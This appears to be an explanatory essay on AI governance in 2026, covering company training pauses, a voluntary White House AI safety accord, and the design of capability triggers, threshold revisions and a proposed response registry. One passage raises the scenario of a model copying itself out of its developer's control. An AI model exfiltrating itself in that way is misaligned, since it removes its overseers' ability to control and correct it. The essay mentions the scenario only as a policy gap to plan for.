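Anthropic also slowed down. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It had dropped its pause pledge six months earlier, so a company evidently doesn't need a pledge to make a short pause. In an April revision of its policy, Anthropic had made clear that it might pause even when its remaining commitments didn't require it.

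The companies paused because something had gone wrong, and they decided themselves when to restart, so these pauses are not examples of cheap measures leading to costly ones or replacing them. Still, they confirm that a developer can stop and restart training within days, which nobody can do with a country's power stations. A government that limited training and later found the danger small could lift the limit without writing off physical infrastructure, though it would have lost time and perhaps a lead over other countries.

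The pauses are poor evidence that companies would accept a longer limit. On the four-month doubling trend, a competitor that carried on would gain about 6 per cent in task length during an 11-day pause. That is a small disadvantage to accept in order to repair a serious security flaw, which a company would want to do anyway.

In July, before any of these pauses, AI company employees addressed the speed of AI development in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter didn't restrict anything, so it isn't evidence of whether no-regret measures lead to more demanding ones or replace them.

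### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. Each company agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, appoint an outside auditor, and have a board committee review the findings. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is voluntary, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

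Of the events of 2026, the accord looks most like a cheap measure taken in place of a costly one. Calls for regulation were growing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and the White House responded with a light approach that Trump described as self-policing. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

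But the administration had already rejected sweeping federal legislation several times. Similarly, the first President Bush's government offered voluntary lighting schemes in 1992 after refusing binding emission targets. In both cases, the voluntary measure may have reflected the government's reluctance to regulate without increasing it. If the accord has weakened support for a law, it is more likely to have done so among legislators and voters who had wanted one. In the nudge experiments, people overrated an easy policy until someone told them how little it would achieve, so explaining plainly what the accord leaves out might limit this effect.

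The accord could also lead to stricter measures. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that it includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". On 3 December officials and the companies set the first dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have board committees review their compliance by the same date.

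If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the accord doesn't specify what an auditor must test. It is also voluntary, so officials will learn less about enforcement from it than California's officials learned from the state's smog rules.

Other parts of the government may gain that experience. The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. It has told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) and is considering how existing liability laws could apply to them. These steps could lead to binding rules, but so far the accord has postponed deciding whether to have any.

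### Triggers for stricter measures

Governments could guard against displacement by adopting the consensus measures and stating in advance what would trigger stricter ones, as adaptation pathways do with sea levels. An AI law could require audits immediately and limit deployment if auditors found that a system had reached a specified capability. Anthropic has set a goal of publishing proposals for a "regulatory ladder", in which rules become stricter as the risk rises.

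A trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose governments want a limit in place before any system can complete a project that would take a skilled person 2,000 hours, about a working year, and they need 18 months to introduce it. If the length of task that systems can complete doubles every four months, governments should act when it reaches about 88 hours. With a doubling time of 89 days the trigger should be about 28 hours, and with 196 days it should be about 290. All three are above the 16 hours at which METR stops trusting its own measurements, so governments could not reliably tell when systems had reached the trigger.

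Critics object that people rewrite triggers that start to constrain them. Anthropic's pledge is the clearest case, and the company has kept revising its remaining thresholds. In April and July 2026 it changed the threshold for AI that automates research, and in May it changed the one for new chemical and biological weapons. The July revision addressed a case in which AI progress would have slowed to half its former speed, but AI tools kept it at full speed. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because progress might then continue at the same pace instead of accelerating.

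That may well be a better definition. Anthropic was trying to identify the start of rapid self-improvement and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". Triggers sometimes need correcting, as American water managers found when their definitions of drought went out of date. But when a company both sets a threshold and judges whether it has crossed it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a correction or a way to avoid its commitments. Williams and Freund report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, since doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause. All 12 policies that METR examined allow for updates, including those with conditions for halting development.

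Uncertainty about where the danger begins also makes cooperation harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments based on climate change in which players could avert a disaster by jointly contributing enough money. When they didn't know how much was enough, or how bad the disaster would be, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

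Uncertainty about how much safety spending is needed can remove a company's reason to contribute. Suppose a disaster will cost ten companies $30 million each unless together they spend $100 million on safety. If nine have paid $10 million each, the tenth can avoid a $30 million loss by paying the last $10 million. Now suppose the amount needed could be anything from $50 million to $150 million, all equally likely. Each extra $1 million within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $3 million to the ten companies together but only $300,000 to the one that pays, so each company does better by not paying.

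Mengesha's main complaint is that companies' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control without being able to improve itself. Existing policies have no clear trigger for that case, and the people responsible might discuss it for the first time during the emergency. In public health, by contrast, international rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time.

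Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses to scenarios chosen by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would be used to find gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public computing resources or government contracts, and companies that failed to respond when their own triggers were met could forfeit a bond.

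A registry would make it harder for companies to quietly rewrite their commitments, because each filing would be dated and others could compare it with the last. It would also let each company see what the others had promised to do. But Mengesha acknowledges that companies resist fixed triggers because these limit their freedom to respond to competitors. The bonds would also have to be very large, since a company that expected a pause to cost $500 million would rather forfeit a $50 million bond than pause.

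Putting triggers into law would take the decision away from the companies. But a legislature can amend its own laws, and a trigger that is hard to change may become useless as the technology changes. One compromise would be to let an independent body update the tests, while only the legislature could change what happens when a system fails them. Companies could then get a bad test corrected without escaping the consequences of failing.

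That would work within one country. Between countries, each government is likely to make its limits depend on what the others do. Australia did this with its emissions limits, and Anthropic now makes its own limits depend on what its competitors do. Such promises take effect only if each side can check on the others. Governments would therefore need an earlier trigger to start building verification, so that it is ready before the trigger for a limit is reached.
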